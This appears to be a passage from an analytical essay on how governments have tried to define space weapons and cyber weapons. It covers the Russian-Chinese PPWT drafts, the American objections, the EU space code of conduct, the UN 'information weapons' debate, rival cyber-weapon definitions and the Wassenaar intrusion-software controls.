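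According to Jeffrey Lewis (2004), an American arms control scholar, Russia and China then prepared an unofficial paper on terms and definitions. They followed it with a formal working paper, *Definition issues regarding legal instruments on the prevention of the weaponization*. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Discussion on Importance of Preventing an Arms Race* (2006) summarises a debate on the subject in June 2006. Fiona Paterson of the United Kingdom observed that governments disagreed on whether a weapon for defending satellites belonged in the same class as one for attacking them. Germany's ambassador expected trouble over definitions and verification but did not think it should keep the Conference from starting work. The Conference set up no negotiating committee, so delegates did not have to settle these points.

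On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed a defunct Chinese weather satellite. The impact left an estimated 35,000 pieces of debris, according to Britt's *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space* (2024). On 12 February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented the full draft treaty, the PPWT, on behalf of Russia and China, but it would not have banned the missile that China had tested.

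### The wording of 2008 and 2014

*Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008) gives an English version of the first draft. The draft defines a weapon in outer space as a device "placed in outer space, based on any physical principle" and "specially produced or converted" to eliminate, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of objects in space, on the Earth or in the air. The definition also covers devices made to kill people or to harm parts of the biosphere on which people depend.

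Russia and China submitted a revised text with Borodavkin and Wu's *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Conference, reported in *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (2014) that every article had changed but that it saw no new elements at first glance. Some of the small changes still affect what the treaty would ban.

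Under both drafts, a device has been "placed" in space if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or is permanently located in space. This wording resolves disputes that Su reports over what placement means in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Because part of an orbit is enough, the definition covers partial-orbit missiles of the kind the Soviet Union developed in the 1960s. A missile that climbs to its target without entering orbit is not placed in space. The 2008 draft also set the lower edge of space at 100 kilometres. The 2014 draft dropped the figure, but this made little difference because a satellite cannot stay in orbit much below that height.

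The words "any physical principle" cover lasers, microwave beams and radio jammers as well as weapons that strike their targets. They rule out the kind of argument the Reagan administration made about lasers and the ABM Treaty. In 2014 the phrase became "by using any principles of physics" and moved to the end of the definition. A lawyer could read it there as applying only to the words about harming people and the biosphere, though the drafters probably intended no change in meaning.

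The words "specially produced or converted" define a space weapon by its purpose. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China propose treaty banning space weapons* criticised this limit in the first draft, which leaves out satellites that could do the same damage but have another purpose. The 2014 text removed "specially". Under the first draft, the owner of a craft built both to repair satellites and to disable them could have argued that it was not specially produced for harm. That argument is weaker under the 2014 text, although an accuser would still have to prove what the builder intended. The 2014 text also extended the definition to any "component" of a space object, so a weapon mounted on an otherwise ordinary satellite counts.

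The phrase "normal functioning" extends the definition beyond destruction. A satellite built to blind another satellite's camera for ten minutes is a weapon under both drafts, even if the camera recovers completely. So is a satellite built to jam radars on the ground, because the target need not be in space. Neither draft explains what counts as normal.

Both drafts also ban force against space objects, whatever equipment the attacker uses. The 2008 draft defined force as any hostile action against a space object, including temporary disruption of its functioning and deliberate changes to its orbit. The 2014 draft dropped temporary disruption and changes of orbit, and defined force as an action "intended to inflict damage" on an object under another state's jurisdiction or control. The 2014 ban also protects only the satellites of parties to the treaty. According to a critique in The Space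 Review, this could leave all other satellites open to interference.

Because of these changes, a satellite built to jam other satellites is a banned weapon under the 2014 draft, but the draft's ban on the use of force probably doesn't cover temporary jamming.

### Four cases

The table applies the two drafts to four systems. The last column covers an attack on another treaty party's satellite where self-defence is not claimed.

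| System | Is it a "weapon in outer space"? | Is an attack with it banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launched from the ground at a satellite | No | Yes, in both drafts |
| Ground-based jammer | No | Yes in 2008; probably not in 2014 if the effect is temporary |
| Orbital missile defence interceptor | Yes, in both drafts | Yes, in both drafts |
| Communications satellite able to jam its neighbour | No, unless somebody built or converted it for jamming | Yes in 2008; probably not in 2014 if the effect is temporary |

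A ground-launched anti-satellite missile falls outside the definition because it never enters orbit. A state could build and deploy such missiles and test them against its own satellites. Christina Rocca, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, pointed this out in the formal US reply to the first draft, *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (Rocca, 2008). She wrote that the 2008 draft would have allowed China's 2007 test because it prohibited only "hostile" actions. The 2014 draft clearly allowed such tests, because it defined force as an action against the objects of other states.

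A ground-based jammer is also outside the definition, because it stays on the Earth. Rocca still read the first draft as banning hostile jamming, because its definition of force included temporary disruption. She noted that this went further than the 2002 working paper, which had not defined force. Under the 2014 wording, a victim of jamming would have to argue that losing a signal for a few hours amounted to damage.

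An orbital missile defence interceptor is a weapon under either draft, even though its purpose is defensive, because it is built to destroy objects in space or in the atmosphere. This resolves Paterson's question about defensive weapons, and it would have stopped the United States from putting missile defences in orbit. The drafts do not limit interceptors based on land or at sea.

The communications satellite is the hardest case. Britt argues that any satellite with the antenna it needs to receive signals can also transmit strongly enough to jam satellites nearby, though it would also need a transmitter on the right frequency. A communications satellite can drown out a neighbour's signal at ground stations within reach of both satellites if the two use the same frequency. It was produced to relay calls and television, so it is not a weapon when launched. Neither draft settles whether a command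 from the ground has "converted" it if its operator later retunes it and points it at a neighbour's customers. Britt adds that satellites in crowded orbits often jam one another by accident, and that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell accidental jamming from deliberate jamming.

### The American objections

Rocca's main complaint was that banning only weapons in orbit would achieve little if a missile or laser on the ground could do the same job. The objection was strong in 2008 because China had already shown that its anti-satellite missile worked, while no state was known to have weapons stationed in orbit. The United States still objected in 2014 that the revised draft did not cover ground-based anti-satellite systems, which it considered "the greatest and most imminent threat". Su contrasts this with China's view that the growing risk was the weaponization of space itself.

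Another objection was that the draft allowed stockpiling, since it did not ban research, development, production or storage on the ground. Rocca argued that a party could build orbital weapons, test them against its own targets on flights that stopped short of orbit, and keep them in a warehouse until it wanted to launch them. Arms controllers call this a breakout capability. An interceptor like the Soviet one of the 1970s would have broken the ban on placing weapons in space only when its owner launched it to attack.

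The draft had no binding system of verification. It said only that verification measures "may be the subject of an additional protocol". Rocca recalled that Russian officials had acknowledged in February 2007 that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic. According to a United Nations summary of a debate that year, an American delegate argued that a treaty would be impossible to verify because any object in space could be a weapon if somebody deliberately put it on a collision course. In 2008, according to another United Nations summary, the American representative said the United States had been pointing out for nearly three decades that nobody could define a space-based "weapon".

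Rocca also asked how the ban on force fitted with the draft's protection of self-defence under the United Nations Charter. A state might destroy a satellite and claim that it had complied with the treaty because it acted in self-defence. The United States had made a similar complaint about the Soviet "hostile acts" exception in 1979, although it had itself proposed relying on the Charter's right of self-defence at the time. Rocca also asked whether developing an anti-satellite weapon or flying close to another country's satellite would count as a threat of force.

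Russia and China accepted some of these criticisms in their second draft, in 2014. It defined a threat as a clear expression of the intention to use force. The first draft had given the treaty's executive organisation an open-ended power to end violations, which Rocca called unacceptable. The second instead allowed the organisation to refer unresolved disputes to the General Assembly or the Security Council. It also changed the requirement for amendments from a majority to consensus. But it did not ban stockpiling or ground-based weapons.

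Further redrafting would not have satisfied the Bush administration. Rocca wrote that limits on American space systems beyond existing agreements were against US interests, and that no ban on space weapons could be verified. Barack Obama's administration took a more open position. Frank Rose, a State Department official, told the Conference in June 2014 that governments should consider only proposals that were equitable, effectively verifiable and good for everyone's security (UN Geneva, 2014). Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Need to Give Up on Peace in Space* criticised the United States for rejecting the PPWT without offering an alternative treaty.

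### Principles first, verification later

Russian officials denied that the treaty ignored ground-based weapons. Their ambassador, Valery Loshchinin, had told the Conference in 2006 that the ban on force would cover any attack on a spacecraft, "whether with the help of anti-satellite devices or by other means". Liu Wei, an arms control official at China's foreign ministry, said in *PPWT*, a presentation given after the second draft appeared, that the treaty was meant to ban behaviour instead of weapons. He argued that states that could neither place weapons in space nor attack satellites would lose their motive for developing anti-satellite weapons, and that the treaty would also discourage them from producing space weapons.

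This answer is weakest on testing and preparation for war. A government that expects its rival to break the treaty in a crisis still has a motive to build anti-satellite missiles, and the draft would let it test them on its own satellites. The European Union told the Conference in 2011 that any treaty would have to deal clearly with such tests (UN Geneva, 2011).

Liu proposed that governments start negotiating and create the conditions for verification as they went along. He did not consider verification indispensable, because the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention had both operated without it. There is a case for negotiating first, since methods for checking satellites were unlikely to attract much money or political attention until governments had agreed on what they were checking. A legal ban would also at least give governments a standard to cite when they saw something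 suspicious.

Neither precedent supports Liu very well. The United States had expected to detect nuclear bombs in orbit without inspections, but it was not confident it could detect small conventional weapons hidden on satellites. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a reason to worry about unverified bans. Rocca had already rejected signing first and negotiating essential provisions later, and the European Union also thought a reference to a possible future protocol was insufficient.

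Under both drafts, the treaty would take effect only after twenty states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States could therefore have taken part in negotiations and then withheld its ratification if the text on verification was too weak.

### Other definitions, and doubts about defining at all

Specialists outside the two governments tried to write a better definition. Two of them, Phillip Baines and Theresa Hitchens, spoke at a 2005 Geneva conference that the Chinese and Russian governments helped to organise. UNIDIR published the proceedings as *Safeguarding Space Security* (2006). Baines was a Canadian foreign ministry adviser trained in aerospace engineering, and Hitchens worked at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, before moving to UNIDIR. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, set out their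 definitions and his objections in Arms Control Wonk's *What is a Space Weapon?* (2010).

Baines defined a weapon as a device, based on any physical principle, "specially designed or modified" to injure or kill a person, "irreparably damage or destroy an object", or make a place unusable. This definition includes an anti-satellite missile on the ground, because the device can be anywhere, but excludes a jammer that does no lasting damage. It would also cover a rifle, so a treaty would have to add where the device or its target must be. Baines believed that a satellite's form follows its function, so its appearance would show whether it was designed as a weapon.

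Krepon doubted this. States had resisted inspections of satellite payloads since the 1950s, and without inspections they were unlikely to agree on what a satellite was for. They also could not reliably tell a missile defence interceptor from a ground-based anti-satellite weapon by looking at it from outside. They would end up arguing over "specially designed or modified", much as they would over the similar words in the PPWT.

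Engineers had studied how to test Baines's idea in orbit. A Canadian study, PAXSAT A, proposed using four satellites to observe others up close and infer their functions. Disguising a weapon adds weight and expense, so some specialists think few governments would do it. Britt thinks it unwise to base a treaty on that assumption. Since 2014 the United States has operated satellites that inspect others in geosynchronous orbit, so Britt overstates the problem when he says that nobody has the means to conduct such inspections. But these are American military satellites, and other governments would have to trust the American findings.

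Hitchens defined space weapons as "destructive systems that operate in outer space", whether launched directly from the Earth or parked in orbit. This definition includes China's missile and orbital interceptors but excludes ground-based lasers and jammers. Krepon liked its concreteness but asked how it would treat a system that leaves a satellite intact but useless, or a missile interceptor that could hit either a warhead or a satellite. He thought a broad definition would rule out military capabilities that states considered essential, while a narrow one would leave many potential anti-satellite weapons unrestricted.

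Krepon concluded that how states act in space matters far more than how they define space weapons. He favoured a norm of "no harmful interference" with space objects and thought governments would agree on the meaning of that phrase much more easily than on a definition of space weapons. The US-Soviet talks of 1978 and 1979 give some reason to doubt this, because the delegations were defining forbidden acts and still could not agree on when a satellite lost its protection. But Krepon is right that a rule on conduct avoids having to classify every satellite. Peace Magazine's *No to Weapons in Space* contains a simple version of such a rule, a pledge not to deliberately damage or destroy space assets with any equipment, "whether exclusively military or multi-use in nature".

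Lewis added a narrower proposal to Krepon's article, a ban on the testing, deployment and use of kinetic anti-satellite weapons, which destroy a satellite by colliding with it and scatter debris. The ban would not cover jammers, lasers or most other doubtful cases. Britt notes that outsiders can usually tell when a destructive test has taken place, how it was done and who did it. The debris also threatens every country's satellites. The ban on deployment would have been much harder to apply, because American warships still carried the type of missile defence interceptor that the United States had used against its own satellite in February 2008. Britt also warns that a ban on kinetic weapons would encourage states to develop other kinds.

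### The European code of conduct

In December 2008 the European Union published a voluntary draft code of conduct for outer space, the first large diplomatic attempt to regulate hostile acts there without defining a weapon. In a 2009 United Nations debate, the EU said the code aimed to limit harmful interference, collisions, accidents and debris. Participating states would refrain from damaging or destroying space objects, except for safety, to reduce debris or in self-defence.

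The code and the PPWT covered almost opposite cases. The PPWT would have allowed China to destroy its own satellite, as it did in 2007, but doing so would have breached the code unless China could justify it under an exception. The US government said it shot down its own satellite in 2008 to protect people from the toxic fuel on board, so it could have relied on the code's safety exception. The PPWT would have banned an orbital missile defence interceptor, which the code would have permitted as long as nobody used it to damage a space object. The Obama administration supported the code and hoped the Europeans would complete it in 2014.

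The European Union published five versions of its draft code of conduct for space activities between 2008 and 2014 and invited governments to negotiate a final text at the United Nations in New York in July 2015. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa issued a joint statement calling for talks under a United Nations mandate. Many other delegations objected that the General Assembly had never authorised the negotiation. Some resented that European officials had written the early drafts before consulting most of the world. The meeting became a general exchange of views, and the European Union did not convene another.

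Several governments also objected to the code's reference to self-defence, which they thought might legitimise fighting in space. Liu argued that voluntary measures were not enough to deal with self-defence and that it belonged in the PPWT. Serra (2020), in *The Legal Framework for Conventional Military Activities in Outer Space*, attributes the code's failure partly to its reliance on voluntary rules to avoid key definitions. But the objections that stopped the New York meeting were mostly about who had written the code and where states should negotiate it, and a definition of "weapon" would not have answered them.

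## 1998 to 2016, "information weapons" at the United Nations and the search for a definition of a cyber weapon

In September 1998, four years after the Geneva committee on space weapons lapsed, Russia asked the United Nations General Assembly to take up weapons in computer networks. It had first sought a joint presidential statement on the subject with the United States. The statement the two governments issued on 2 September covered information security much more briefly than Russian officials had hoped, according to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication in the Context* (Tikk-Ringas, 2012), a history of the United Nations debate. Three weeks later the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the Secretary-General.

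### Russia's proposal

Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated Ivanov's text in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998). Ivanov warned of "information weapons" whose destructive effect might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. He described information wars as actions by one country to damage another's information resources and systems while protecting its own infrastructure, but he did not define an information weapon. The draft resolution attached to the letter invited every government to propose definitions of both terms and to say whether states should ban the development, production or use of "particularly dangerous forms of information weapons".

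Other governments accepted the subject only in milder language. That December, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that did not mention information weapons or a ban. In it, the Assembly asked for views on "basic notions" of information security and on possible international principles.

In 1999 Russia described what it meant by an information weapon. The description, as Tikk-Ringas quotes it, included using information to harm a state's defence, political, economic or other vital systems, and "the mass manipulation of a State's population" to destabilise the country. A virus that shut down a power station would qualify, and so might a foreign broadcast about official corruption, if the government complaining of it believed the broadcaster meant to cause unrest. Ivanov's letter had described damage to systems, but within a year the Russian concept also covered what people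 read and heard.

Observers disagree about what Russia wanted. Tikk writes in *Cyber arms control and resilience* that in 1998 Russia was wary of American information warfare doctrine. Specialists at the Russian defence ministry argued that the United States, as the leader in the field, had little incentive to accept limits. Maurer (2011) quotes the Canadian political scientist Ronald Deibert, who thought Russia was more worried about dissidents organising online than about protecting the internet. These explanations are compatible, since a government could fear both American software and American support for its opponents, and Russia's definition covered both.

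### The Western objections

American officials argued that the Russian approach threatened free speech. In a 2004 submission to the United Nations, the United States said the approach would imply that governments had a right to block information from abroad that they considered politically, socially or culturally disruptive. The underlying difference, according to Hudson Institute's *Controlling Cyber Threats*, was that Western governments tended to think of cyber weapons as software or techniques aimed at an adversary's computers, while Russia and China appeared to include the open content that computers carry.

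In its 2004 submission, the United States also called a convention on military uses of information technology "completely unnecessary", because the law of armed conflict already required any attack to be necessary and proportionate and to limit harm to civilians. It identified criminals, hackers and terrorists as the main threat, and proposed that governments outlaw the misuse of computers and protect their own infrastructure. Britain saw no need for a treaty either.

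The objection about speech was well founded, since Russia's own wording supported it. The legal argument was weaker, because the law of armed conflict governs how states fight but does not stop them from building weapons in peacetime or breaking into each other's networks before a war. The United States also had an advantage to protect. Richard Clarke, who rejected the Russian proposal as an official in the Clinton administration, later wrote that the United States was blocking arms control in cyberspace "almost single-handedly" and that it might be time to reconsider.

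Experts from fifteen governments met in 2004 and 2005 to discuss the subject and failed to agree on a report. Their Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, complained that even with translation the members "spoke different languages" on the essential issues. Shared definitions would not have resolved the main dispute, which, according to A. A. Streltsov, another member of the Russian delegation, was over whether existing international law was enough to regulate hostile uses of the technology.

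From 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution. Maurer and Healey (2016) date the marked change in American policy to the Obama administration, which began to promote international norms for cybersecurity. In 2010 the United States co-sponsored the resolution for the first time. By then the text no longer asked governments for definitions, and "international principles" had become "international concepts" and "possible measures". Maurer writes that agreeing on definitions would arguably have been a first step towards an arms control treaty. If so, the omission made the resolution easier for the United States to support. A second group of experts did reach a consensus in 2010, and recommended that states look for common terms.

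### From the Shanghai agreement to the two codes

Russia found more willing partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that then also included China and four Central Asian states. In June 2009 its members signed an agreement on information security with an annex of definitions. Michigan Public (2010) reported that "information war" included efforts to undermine another state's political, economic and social systems, and "mass psychologic brainwashing". An information weapon was any technology or method used to wage such a war, so the definition depended on the kind of conflict in which the weapon was used rather than on any technical feature.

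The agreement also treated the spread of information "harmful to the spiritual, moral and cultural spheres of other states" as a security threat. American diplomats suspected that Russia saw the agreement as a model for a United Nations treaty. Russian military doctrine soon adopted similar vocabulary. A 2011 paper by the Russian Armed Forces defined military conflict in the information space as a way to settle "international or domestic differences using information weapons". The word "domestic" added to Western governments' worries about how Moscow might apply the term to its own citizens.

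In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the United Nations a draft of a voluntary code of conduct. States that joined would promise not to use information technology for hostile activities or acts of aggression, and not to "proliferate information weapons or related technologies". The code did not define "information weapons" or "related technologies", and the second term could have included much of the software that security companies sell. Participating states would also cooperate to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

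Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, expected trouble over a different clause, which would have committed participants to prevent other states from using their technological advantages to threaten a country's political, economic and social security. He also noted that the code gave governments the central role in running the internet, where companies and civil society had traditionally played a large part. A resolution in the US House of Representatives urged the Obama administration to oppose the code.

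Russia published a more ambitious draft treaty in the same year, the *Convention on International Information Security*. Its list of main threats included the unauthorised use of another government's information resources. Read literally, that wording covers espionage, which Russia and the United States both practised and were unlikely to give up.

Six members of the Shanghai organisation submitted a revised code in January 2015. It dropped the term "information weapons" and the promise not to proliferate them, as well as the reference to hostile activities and acts of aggression. States would instead promise not to use information technology for activities that "run counter to the task of maintaining international peace and security". They would also promise not to use it to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. The drafters removed the phrase about the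 spiritual and cultural environment. They kept the commitment to curb information that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism, and added incitement to ethnic, racial or religious hatred.

After the revision, nobody had to define a weapon to apply the code. The complaint about speech remained, because a government could still describe a foreign news site as interference in its internal affairs. Russia also kept the older idea in its later *Concept of UN Convention on International Information Security*, which again lists uses of technology that harm the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment of States". Western governments did not adopt the 2015 code either, so the word "weapon" had probably been a smaller obstacle than the attempt to regulate content.

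### Why code is hard to classify

Even if governments had left speech out and tried to limit only software that attacks computers, they would still have had to decide which software counted. A cyber weapon needs both a payload and what Lin calls penetration, a way into the system that exploits a flaw. Both parts are difficult to describe in a treaty.

An exploit is a technique for taking advantage of a flaw in software. It may be a short program, but it is essentially knowledge about a mistake in somebody else's software. An attacker can use that knowledge to break in, and the manufacturer can use it to repair the mistake. Burgers and Robinson (2018) point out in *Keep Dreaming* that research on "zero-days", flaws not yet known to the people responsible for fixing them, both improves attack tools and strengthens the defence of existing systems.

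Knowledge is also hard to confiscate. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a munition. Campaigners printed an encryption algorithm on a T-shirt, and MIT Press published the whole source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which anyone abroad could scan to rebuild the program. In 2013 governments turned to export controls again, this time for intrusion software.

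Defenders need many of the same programs as attackers. According to Lin, perhaps the most important beneficial use of cyber weapons is to let defenders test whether their systems can withstand an attack, since harmless imitations may miss a weakness that a real attacker would find. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (Rogers, 2010), a paper for the US Air War College, gives the example of remote administration software. Technicians use it to manage hundreds of computers from one desk, and an intruder with the same access can copy files or shut the machines down. Some programs that security companies classify as malicious are also sold as cheap administration tools.

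A cyber weapon may work against only one target, and only for a time. To design one that can damage a factory, people need to know which machines the factory uses, how its computers control them and which software versions they run. If the owner fixes the flaw that the weapon exploits or replaces the equipment, the weapon may stop working. A treaty that listed particular programs would therefore go out of date much faster than one that listed missiles, and a small change to the code would create a program that was not on the list.

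A nuclear warhead still works after an inspector has seen it, but showing an inspector an unknown exploit reveals the flaw it relies on, which other states can then repair or use themselves. Rogers argues that monitoring could therefore start an arms race. Counting copies would not help much either, because a government could destroy a thousand copies of a program in front of witnesses and keep one.

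Spying and sabotage also begin with the same access. Once inside a network, an intruder can copy a document or delete it, and may not decide which until months later. The intruder can often send a new payload to a program already in place, or type commands by hand without one. Rogers expects governments to exploit this overlap by labelling their attack tools as spying tools, which a treaty would probably not restrict. In 2011 researchers found a program called Duqu that only collected information but shared much of its code with Stuxnet, which had physically destroyed Iranian equipment.

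Joseph Nye, the American political scientist, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia* that a weapon may differ from a non-weapon only in a single line of code or in the user's intent. This is true of exploits and remote access tools, but some payloads are much easier to classify. For example, a program written to spin one model of centrifuge until it breaks has no obvious use in testing the security of an office network. Such payloads still pose a problem for a treaty, because a government can store them secretly and apart from everything needed to deliver them.

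### Three definitions and three tests

Stuxnet is a useful first test because there is now little doubt about its purpose. It spread through USB sticks and local networks, using several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about. It searched for Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular kinds of motor drive. When it found the right arrangement, it changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges and fed the monitoring system false readings so that nothing seemed wrong. According to Lin, it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, after its makers had tested it at Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. The United States and possibly Israel are widely believed to be responsible. Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers that were not connected to centrifuges, and did little harm to them.

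The second test case is a penetration-testing toolkit such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits and payloads that the programmer H. D. Moore began in 2003. Security staff use it to break into their own systems as a test, but criminals also use it to attack other people's. In July 2010, soon after Stuxnet became public, Metasploit's developers added an exploit for one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used. The third case is an unused exploit stored on a computer without a payload.

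In 2012, Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney, then both at King's College London, proposed an influential definition of a cyber weapon, which Burgers and Robinson quote in full. It covers computer code that is used, or designed to be used, to cause or threaten physical, functional or mental harm to living things, systems or structures. The definition excludes programs that only steal information. It also excludes newspaper articles and broadcasts, because they are not code, although "mental harm" might include a program that bombarded people with frightening messages.

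The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013 bases its definition on the law of war. A group of legal and military experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it does not bind any government. It defines means of cyber warfare as "cyber weapons and their associated cyber systems", and cyber weapons as those means that by design, use or intended use can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about when a computer that stops working counts as damaged. Most thought it did if the owner had to replace physical parts, and some thought it also did if the owner had to reinstall the operating system.

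Trey Herr, an American researcher, published a model in 2014 that describes a cyber weapon by its parts. Malicious software is a weapon in this model if it combines a propagation method to carry it to the target, one or more exploits to get it in, and a payload designed to cause destructive physical or digital effects. Spying software may have the first two parts but does not qualify, because its payload is not designed to cause such effects.

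| Case | Rid and McBurney | *Tallinn Manual* | Herr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Penetration-testing toolkit | Only if somebody uses it to threaten or cause harm | Only if somebody uses it, or intends to, for an attack that injures or damages | No, unless somebody adds a destructive payload and a way to deliver it |
| Unused exploit | Depends on why its author wrote it | Depends on its intended use | No |

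All three definitions include Stuxnet, but specialists needed several months after its discovery to work out that its payload altered the speed of motors. Lin observes that the effects of a cyber weapon remain unknown until the payload runs or somebody can analyse all of it. An inspector who had found Stuxnet on a government server in 2008 would have needed the same expertise as those specialists, and probably some knowledge of Iranian centrifuges.

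The toolkit is harder to classify. Rid and McBurney's definition judges it by what each user does, so two identical copies can have different legal status. This is reasonable for a court judging an attack, which has a defendant and a victim, but it does not help a government that must declare its weapons before anyone has used them. Herr's model avoids most of the difficulty because the toolkit's standard payloads mainly give the user control of a computer and do not destroy anything. But a user with control can then wipe the disk by hand, without any destructive payload for an inspector to find.

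The largest gap in these definitions concerns unused exploits. Under the first two, an exploit held by a military unit that plans to sabotage a railway may be a weapon, while an identical exploit held by the railway's security consultant is not. Under Herr's definition, neither is a weapon. A state could therefore collect hundreds of exploits, keep its destructive payloads elsewhere and combine them shortly before an attack. Rocca had raised a similar objection about stockpiling under the PPWT.

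The definitions also disagree about attacks that do no lasting damage. In 2007, attackers overwhelmed Estonian government, media and banking websites with traffic, which kept many citizens from using them for an extended period. Rid and McBurney's definition covers code used this way, because it causes functional harm. The flooding would not count as damage under the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, because nobody had to replace any equipment. Herr's model fits the case badly, because flooding a website requires no exploit in the website itself and no payload inside it. Maurer notes that people still disputed whether such flooding was an attack or a form of protest.

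Herr's model is the most useful of the three for a technician who has the whole program, and Rid and McBurney's is better for judging someone's conduct. The *Tallinn Manual* serves lawyers who must decide whether armed forces may use a particular tool in war. None of the three would let a foreign inspector reliably identify a weapon before its use, and none was written for a treaty with that purpose.

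### "I don't know what a cyber weapon is"

At a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee hearing in May 2016, senators asked Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, about agreements like those on weapons of mass destruction. He replied, "I don't know what a cyber weapon is," according to Defense One's *Why WMD-like treaties are unlikely with cyber*.

Painter explained that a cyber weapon could be dual-use and that researchers used malicious software to protect systems. Restrictions on tools could therefore hinder companies and governments defending themselves, and the technology was changing too quickly for such restrictions to work. The government had instead chosen to look at what an operation did and what it targeted, for example whether the target was critical infrastructure. States had agreed on voluntary norms along these lines at the United Nations the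 year before.

Parts of the US government had already found definitions they could use. In 2011 the Air Force ordered legal reviews of "cyber capabilities", which it defined as devices or software payloads intended to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's systems or data. The definition excluded tools meant only to gain access for spying. In 2013 the Air Force designated six cyber tools as weapons, partly to help them compete for funds. It could define weapons by their intended use because it knew what its own programs were for. Painter was referring to a definition that would have to cover other countries' programs, whose purpose American officials could only infer.

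Judging cyber operations by their effects does not settle every dispute. Intruders whom American officials linked to China stole millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, regarded the theft as espionage and said they would have done the same to China given the chance. The theft destroyed nothing, so a rule against destructive effects would not have prohibited it. A rule based on the importance of the stolen information would also have restricted American spying.

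Painter also doubted the value of very clear limits. He said that if a government announced exactly which effects would provoke retaliation, adversaries could act just short of that threshold, believing they were safe. He welcomed some deliberate ambiguity in American strategy. Such ambiguity may help deter attackers, but it makes it harder for states to agree in advance on which effects are forbidden.

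## 2013 to 2026, export controls on intrusion software

While delegates at the United Nations were still arguing over information weapons, a smaller group of states, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed on a technical definition of one kind of cyber tool. The Arrangement is an export control group founded in 1996. It had 41 members in 2013 and has 42 today, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. Members agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods, and revise both each December. The lists have no legal force in a country until its government writes them into law. Companies there must then apply to the government for a licence to export a listed item.

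In December 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. Mulbry (2021), in *Arms Control 2.0*, links the change to exports to countries with a history of human rights abuses, such as Libya. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware marketed to secret police agencies. This was easier than writing an arms control treaty because the members were deciding which sales to supervise, and no government had to give up its own hacking tools or show them to anyone.

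### The definition and the items it controlled

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule from the US export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reproduces the agreed definition of intrusion software. The software must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as confining a program to a closed-off part of the computer. It must also either extract or change data, as spyware does, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the computer carries out instructions from outside, as most exploits do.

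This definition does not refer to war, harm or the content of messages, so it avoids the dispute over speech that had divided Russia and the West. It also applies whether or not the computer's owner has agreed.

The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled the technology (technical know-how) for developing it, and any system, equipment or program made specially for its "generation, operation or delivery" or for "communication with" it. With a product like FinFisher, the exporter needs a licence for the system that police use to build the spy program, send it to a phone and read what comes back, but nobody needs one for the copy on the phone. If that copy were controlled, a journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item, and an antivirus company would have needed permission to send a sample to a foreign colleague. The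 digital rights group Access Now blames some of the confusion that followed on this separation between the definition of intrusion software and the controlled items.

### What the wording caught by accident

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, objected that ordinary software constantly changes how other programs run. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts running programs so that engineers can repair or monitor them. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the way Windows ran. The definition also requires software to be designed to escape detection or defeat protections, which weakens both examples because neither product was built mainly for that.

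The definition obviously risked covering debuggers, which let an engineer pause another program and change what it does, so the drafters exempted them by name, along with reverse-engineering tools and a few other products. Because they exempted products rather than techniques, the maker of a similar tool with a different name could not be sure whether it was exempt.

The controls caused a more serious problem for exploit research. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, explained in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", because researchers cannot show that a flaw exists without a working program that uses it. The exploit itself needed no licence, but the controls on "generation" covered software that generates exploits automatically, which researchers use to find out which flaws most urgently need repair.

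The control on technology also affected reports of flaws. A researcher in Germany who finds a flaw in an American program will often send the manufacturer an explanation of how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. US rules exempt published information, so a researcher could have avoided the need for a licence by publishing the flaw, but attackers would then have learned of it before the manufacturer had fixed it.

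The definition also risked covering self-updating software, since an updater delivers outside instructions that change how a program runs. An updater that had to get past a computer's protections to do this could arguably meet the whole definition.

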